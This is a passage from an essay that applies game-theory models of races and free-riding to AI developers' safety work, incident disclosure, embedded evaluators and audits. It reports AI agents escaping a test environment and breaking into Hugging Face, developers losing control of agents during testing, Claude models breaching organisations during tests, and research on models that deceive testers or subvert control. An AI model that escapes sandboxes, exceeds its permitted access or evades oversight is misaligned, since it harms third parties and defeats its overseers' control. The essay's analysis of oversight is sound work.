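**Both teams know both capabilities.** Suppose one team leads by 0.4. If it chooses a safety level of 0.4, its rival could catch up only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain if the rival won. If the leader were any safer, the rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead is 0.5, but leads above 1 add no safety, so the average safety level is 0.48 and the risk of disaster is 0.52.

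The table also shows the risk when enmity is lower.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, e = 1 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.25 | 0 |
| Their own capability | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Both capabilities | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Whether it is better for them to know both capabilities or only their own depends on how hostile the teams are to each other and how much capability matters. If capability hardly matters, so that the team taking the most risk usually wins, the teams take no precautions.

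More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When no team knows any team's capability and e is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.70. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak.

These results are about seeing a rival's capability and do not show what would happen if teams could see each other's precautions. In the first case, if both teams agreed to be completely safe, each would expect a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.375. But a team that secretly lowered its safety level to 0.90 would raise its payoff to 0.508. This gain is small, but the other team has the same temptation, and each cut gives the rival a reason to make another until both reach 0.75. To keep such an agreement, the teams would need a way to check each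 other's safety before the race was over.

### When the leader does not always win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states again choose their safety levels without seeing each other's, and performance is still capability minus safety, but better performance only makes a state more likely to win. The size of this effect depends on m, which they call the decisiveness of the race. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

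Suppose both states know they are equally capable, and a rival's success is worth nothing to either. Let m measure how much small advantages matter. A state that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by mx/4, but loses x/2 because it is less safe when it wins. These effects balance when its safety level is 2/m. States are therefore completely safe if m is 2 or less, but their safety level falls to 0.5 when m is 4 and 0.2 when m is 10.

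If the states learn instead that one of them leads by 1, the race becomes much safer. When m is 4, the leader takes every precaution and still wins 78% of the time. The other state lowers its safety level to 0.32, because its precautions matter only if it wins, which is unlikely. The risk of disaster is 0.15, compared with 0.5 when the states are equally capable.

Learning about a rival can therefore increase or reduce the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races. In those races, the harm from discovering that the rival is close outweighs the benefit of discovering that it is far away. This qualifies the earlier model's warning about too much information, which assumed a race in which the slightest lead was decisive.

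Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster, as they could if both states run dangerous experiments before either wins. They found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. Part of a state's safety effort then goes toward making its rival's victory safer, which it values less than making its own victory safer. As in the project game, each side carries the full burden of work that also benefits the other.

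The race to build the atomic bomb shows how uncertainty about a rival can also encourage risk-taking. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. This example fits the idea that secrecy can be dangerous, but we cannot tell from it how much safer the project would have been with better information.

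The size of the gap between rivals matters in other models too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

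The leader may be able to persuade its rival to stay out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides prefer to keep this agreement even without outside enforcement. Wu's rule also compensates the side that does not win, but only after the discovery, and somebody has to enforce the payment.

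### Waiting for a teammate or racing a rival

People are tempted to wait for each other when they share a prize and to take risks when they compete for it. To compare the two temptations, suppose the researcher who succeeds in the project game still gets 1, but the other gets only 1 − e. As in the running example, they start at even odds, with a discount rate of 0.1 and an effort cost of 0.2.

When e is 0, a researcher who postpones a unit of work saves 0.2 if her colleague succeeds in the meantime. When e is higher, she also gives up the chance that her own work would have succeeded first. If the project is feasible, giving up that chance lowers her payoff by e per unit of postponed work when her colleague succeeds. Raising e from 0 to 0.1 doubles each researcher's starting pace from 0.3 to 0.6. Once e reaches 0.2, waiting has no advantage, and both researchers work at full effort until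 their belief falls to 0.2.

In these examples, a modest advantage for the winner is enough to prevent procrastination. A larger one cannot make the teammates work any faster, but it makes the AI race more dangerous. When each of two teams knows only its own capability and μ is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 0.21 if e is 0.2, 0.33 if e is 0.5, and 0.50 if e is 1.

The right advantage depends on the numbers used, and neither model includes anyone who chooses both how hard to work and how safe to be. Even at 0.2, the race is far from safe, because a weak team still gains by taking fewer precautions than a stronger one.

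## Safety effort at rival AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others compete to build more capable AI systems. All of them would benefit from knowing how to make such systems safe, but each sees only part of the others' safety work. Nobody appears to have applied Bonatti and Hörner's models to AI developers, so any conclusions about these companies are inferred from the theory.

In the closest study, *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) examine when competing firms release AI products that may be unsafe. They find that competition can distort the timing in either direction. A firm that gains by being first may release too early, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. A firm may also delay its release to free-ride on what it can learn from its rivals' experiments.

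AI developers resemble players in the project game when they look for ways to make their systems safe, and players in the breakdown model when they use systems that may be dangerous. A company could leave safety research to others while rushing to use its systems, so evidence of a race does not rule out free-riding on safety.

### Safety research as a shared project

Suppose several developers want a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its testers. Such a method may not exist. Each developer pays for its own researchers and computing power, and if one publishes a working method, the others can use it too. The table compares this situation with the project game.

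| Assumption in the project game | AI developers |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone else's effort | Mostly true of work on a particular problem |
| Everyone sees a success at once | True only if the developer publishes it and others can confirm it |
| A success is worth the same to everyone | Partly true, since the finder may gain customers or a better reputation |
| Fruitless work makes everyone more pessimistic | Partly true, but others have to guess how much work has failed |
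| A success ends the work | Rarely true, since new systems may need new methods |
| All members are equally able | False |

Published papers show what worked, but not how many people tried or how many attempts failed. Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what developers disclose about outside testing. OpenAI, for example, gave assessors early versions of GPT-5 and the planned release version, but the assessors needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from the pre-release period. A rival can use the indicator to compare procedures, but cannot tell from it how hard a developer is working on a particular problem.

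Even accurate totals for safety spending and staff would not show a developer how much effort is going into the particular problem it hopes somebody else will solve. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also repeats a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, though any such count depends on whose work qualifies. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers information about its computing power and training commercially sensitive.

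Developers also have reasons to keep their results private. A forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, suggests that a developer may withhold safety research that competitors could use to make their systems more capable. The developer may also delay publication until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. But a serious failure at one company could put customers off AI in general, so every developer has some interest in helping the others avoid one.

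Delaying publication can remove the reason to wait for a rival. In the running example, waiting has no advantage once a colleague's success is worth 0.2 less to a researcher than her own. If a developer announces a success immediately but publishes the method 2.2 units of time later, the method is worth about 0.2 less to its rival at a discount rate of 0.1. Both developers would then work at full effort, and would either succeed or give up within 0.69 units of time. But the one that did not succeed would go without the method for more than three times that long, and its users would be less safe in the meantime.

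In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were at least as well aligned as its own, meaning they behaved as people intended. It found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were generally good at prioritising the right instructions, but less good at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards.

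Each company learned how the other's finished models behaved, but the effort that had gone into making them safe and the research still under way remained hidden. The tests did not cover GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, which came out later.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that developers also share methods, incident reports and computing power for safety work. In the project game, if sharing computing power cut the cost of effort from 0.2 to 0.1, each of the two researchers would start at a pace of 0.8 instead of 0.3, and their chance of success would rise from 0.375 to 0.444.

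There is no direct evidence that developers wait for each other's solutions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because they must pay for it upfront and others can benefit from the results. This argument draws on the general economics of research, and companies might also neglect safety because they place little value on it.

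A developer that had been waiting for a rival to solve a shared problem should work harder when it learns that the rival has stopped, whereas the news should make no difference to a developer that placed little value on a solution. Observing the response would therefore be one way to tell the two apart.

### Failures that come to light late

In the breakdown model, the risky technology could be AI agents with light safeguards. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Light safeguards save time and money if the agents behave well, but a breakdown occurs if the agents cause serious trouble.

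Several breakdowns of this kind came to light in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

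The table shows how well the breakdown model fits.

| Assumption in the breakdown model | AI developers |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees how much risk a rival takes | Largely true of systems that a company uses internally |
| Everyone hears of a breakdown at once | Often false |
| A breakdown proves that the technology is dangerous for everyone | Uncertain, since the cause may be specific to one company |
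| Everyone stops using the technology after a breakdown | False, since developers add safeguards and continue |
| A breakdown harms only the firm responsible | False |
| Everyone survives to use the lesson | True so far |

Incidents have often become public only months after they happened. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from May, and an agent's access to Medicare in June also became public.

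The Hugging Face attack became known much sooner because the victim noticed it. It happened on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On July 21, OpenAI announced its own part in the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

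When incidents are disclosed late, a lack of recent reports is not reassuring. Suppose a practice, if dangerous, would cause one incident every six months on average, and a rival has used it for six months without reporting any. If incidents become public at once, an observer who started at even odds should put the probability that the practice is dangerous at 0.27. If incidents take three months to become public, the observer can draw conclusions only about the first three months, so the probability is still 0.38.

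Late disclosure also gives firms less reason to wait and watch each other. In the earlier two-firm example, one firm won't join the other in using the risky process until it thinks the probability that the process is dangerous has fallen to 0.32. If breakdowns never became public, each firm could learn nothing from the other and would start at any probability below 0.73. Secrecy would therefore end the free-riding, but each firm would have to discover the danger through its own failures. When the firms are AI developers, those failures also harm others.

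What developers learn from a rival's failure depends on its cause. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed "an internal culture at OpenAI", while OpenAI replied that "every major AI lab" had identified the same challenge. The attack reveals little about other companies' systems if Bonta is right, but it is a warning to all of them if OpenAI is.

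Suppose another developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its own practices are dangerous, and a 50% chance that any danger is common to both companies. A breakdown at OpenAI should raise the developer's estimate to 65%. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, where any danger is always common to everyone, the estimate would rise to 100%.

The lawsuit may also discourage companies from reporting failures. California is seeking a penalty of up to $2,500 for each proven violation, and Bonta's complaint relies partly on what OpenAI reported. Penalties give a company a reason to avoid harming others, but they also give it a reason to stay silent if reporting an incident makes a penalty more likely. A separate penalty for late reporting could offset the incentive to stay silent.

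In Bonatti and Hörner's remedy, firms that benefit from a warning help pay for the breakdown that produced it. A similar payment would give AI developers a reason to report incidents promptly. But the payment in the model reflects only what the warning is worth to other firms. If it also covered part of the harm to outsiders, developers could become less careful.

### Evaluators inside the companies

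An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company and reports on its safety. Such reports could let rivals and the public learn of an incident sooner.

They could also help developers restrain one another, as Fudenberg and Koh show in their model of two firms. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm's system is ahead of safety research. The firms can agree to develop no faster than safety research allows, and each can threaten to race if the other breaks the agreement. But each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system, so a firm can secretly speed up and gain a lead before its rival responds.

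Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount the future at 20% a year. If the annual risk of disaster is 6% whenever a system is ahead of safety research, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint can last only if hidden progress is revealed within about eight months. At a risk of 7%, the limit is about 17 months. Below 5%, even immediate disclosure isn't enough, and at 15% or more, restraint can last however long progress stays hidden.

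In this model, safety research advances on its own, so firms cannot free-ride on each other's safety work. The result therefore supports revealing how capable a firm's systems are, but it does not show whether firms should reveal how much safety research they do.

The project game is a reason for caution about reporting on research effort, because developers can become discouraged when they see a rival work without success. In the breakdown model, however, firms do better when they can see each other's risks. Evaluators are therefore most clearly useful when they report on incidents and risky practices. Reports on research effort help only if an idle developer risks losing its rivals' cooperation.

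*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes monitoring the computing power a developer spends on safety from publishing what developers discover. If every developer immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead by doing more research. Each would also fully account for the danger, because its research would raise one hazard shared by all. In an example with three developers, removing only the contest between them leaves the share of their effort that goes to research at 0.33%, while publishing their findings can lower it to 0.06%, the share they would choose together. But a developer that kept some research private would again have a reason to speed up.

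Embedding outside evaluators is a much more limited step. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Infobae reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but cannot veto publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

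Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs the company's permission to publish. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies also do other business together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have such ties.

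OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement as a pilot.

The assessments differ in length and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will begin with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

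Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

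Two of the restrictions matter especially for learning from failures. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses. Transluce cannot publicly share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders are least likely to notice those models' failures.

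Short visits also limit what evaluators can find. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. The team had so much material to review that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it considered much less reliable than human researchers. If evaluators would catch only half of all incidents, a clean report lowers the log-odds of danger half as much as it would if they caught them all.

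Still, outside testers do find failures. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which its models exceeded a test's intended limits. These happened during the partners' own evaluations, so testing can cause failures as well as reveal them.

### Audits, the White House accord and pauses

Embedded evaluation depends on each company's consent, but Illinois's Senate Bill 315 mandates annual independent audits of the safety practices of the most advanced AI models (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

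Such audits fit the breakdown model if the auditors' findings become public. An outside authority can also penalize a company that falls short, which the members of Holmström's teams could not do themselves with a balanced budget.

The main weakness of annual audits is that a company that relaxes its safeguards just after one may not be audited again for almost a year. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's formula, even an annual report on capability would come too late if the risk of disaster were 6%, though not if it were 7%.

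In Georgiadis's model, a check partway through a project also leads members to put off work, because their teammates will help make up any shortfall. This applies to safety audits only if rivals would do the work a company leaves undone. A company might expect a rival to develop a missing research method, but not to fix the company's own neglected security.

The Illinois law may not survive in its present form. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

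The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent board committee.

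Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company cannot easily tell whether another is keeping its promises, let alone respond quickly if it isn't.

The regular meetings might still help a little by coordinating when companies take risks, as the go-between does in Bonatti and Hörner's model. OpenAI has also linked its embedded assessments to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the promise may have had some effect. But Altman made his more ambitious pledge before the accord existed.

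*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests a compulsory alternative. If the law required AI developers to buy insurance from a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), they would all have to contribute to safety research through it. Developers could not free-ride, because none could benefit from the research without paying its share. Someone would also have to decide which research to fund.

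Another possible remedy is a pause in developing or using more capable systems. A pause with a fixed end date could act as a deadline for safety research if developers needed a solution before they resumed. In the project game, however, a deadline works because success after it is worth nothing, whereas a safety method found a week after a pause ends would still be useful.

In the running example, at even odds and at the last moment before the deadline, a unit of work brings a net benefit of 0.30 if a later success is worthless. If a later success is instead worth 10% less than one before the deadline, and the researchers would otherwise continue at their slow pace, doing the work now instead of later brings a net benefit of 0.05, so the last-minute incentive is one sixth as strong.

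By contrast, an open-ended pause, lasting until somebody finds a solution, gives developers a reason to start the research faster, because each loses money while it waits. In the running example, a loss of 0.05 per unit of time for each researcher raises their starting pace from 0.30 to 0.55. This depends on everyone expecting the pause to last. If a developer can resume whenever it likes, it has less reason to hurry the research.

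*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* discusses pauses that depend on safety thresholds. This approach ties a pause to danger instead of a date, but developers would have to agree on how to measure the thresholds and when it was safe to continue.

The breakdown model is an argument against pauses, because firms that stop using a technology also stop learning whether it is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause helps because safety research continues in the meantime. The value of a pause in practice therefore depends on whether developers use the time for research or wait for others to do it.

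### Catastrophe, rivalry and work that never ends

People can learn these lessons from failures only if they survive them. If the first serious breakdown is a catastrophe, it may harm everyone and come too late to serve as a warning, so Bonatti and Hörner's model could make taking risks with AI look much more attractive than it is.

Smaller failures may warn developers instead. Suppose that a dangerous practice causes nine minor incidents for every catastrophe, and that developers would stop after the first incident they heard about. The chance that a catastrophe would happen before they stopped would be 10%, rising to 18% if developers concealed half of the minor incidents. Prompt disclosure therefore reduces the risk but cannot remove it, and it does not help against a danger that produces no minor incidents.

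In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk of catastrophe is low but hold back when it is high enough, even though they care only about their own profits. Firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to cooperate. But restraint depends on firms recognising the risk, and they may disagree about how large it is.

A second objection is that AI developers are in too much of a hurry to wait for one another. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms race to develop advanced AI. Lawfare notes that OpenAI says in its charter that it is concerned about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

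*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they show how rivalry can affect people's choices, not how AI companies behave.

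However, developers can race each other on capability while each waits for the others to do the safety work. The race may even worsen free-riding on safety by making researchers and computing power more expensive to spare. If this raised the cost of effort in the running example from 0.2 to 0.3, each researcher's starting pace would fall from 0.30 to 0.13, and the chance of success would fall from 0.375 to 0.286. Private rewards for safety would reduce free-riding, since a developer that could win customers with a safer product would have less reason to wait.

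The objection is stronger for the decision to use risky systems. In the breakdown model, a firm that waits loses only the savings from the cheaper process. An AI developer that waits may also lose customers to a rival and never catch up. If that loss is large enough, the developer will start early even though waiting would let it learn from the rival's experience. Choi and colleagues find that firms may release too early or too late, so competition alone does not imply either outcome.

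The third difficulty is that nobody can say when AI safety work is finished. Even a test of one narrow property may be inconclusive. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research explains that it is hard to know whether a model's results apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

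A success in the project game is certain and final, which may not be true of a success in AI safety. If a developer published a safety method that seemed to work, others might stop looking for a better one and later find that the published method failed on a new AI model. They might also disagree about whether it had ever worked. A more realistic version of the game would allow for false successes and for old problems that return.

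Free-riding can occur even when a project has no single moment of success. It occurs in Georgiadis's model, where members make steady progress towards a known goal, and in Moroni's, where workers complete one task after another. A developer can therefore still be tempted to leave shared safety work to others. The project game's more specific predictions are harder to apply here. Developers who keep making partial progress may become more hopeful over time, so their effort need not dwindle.
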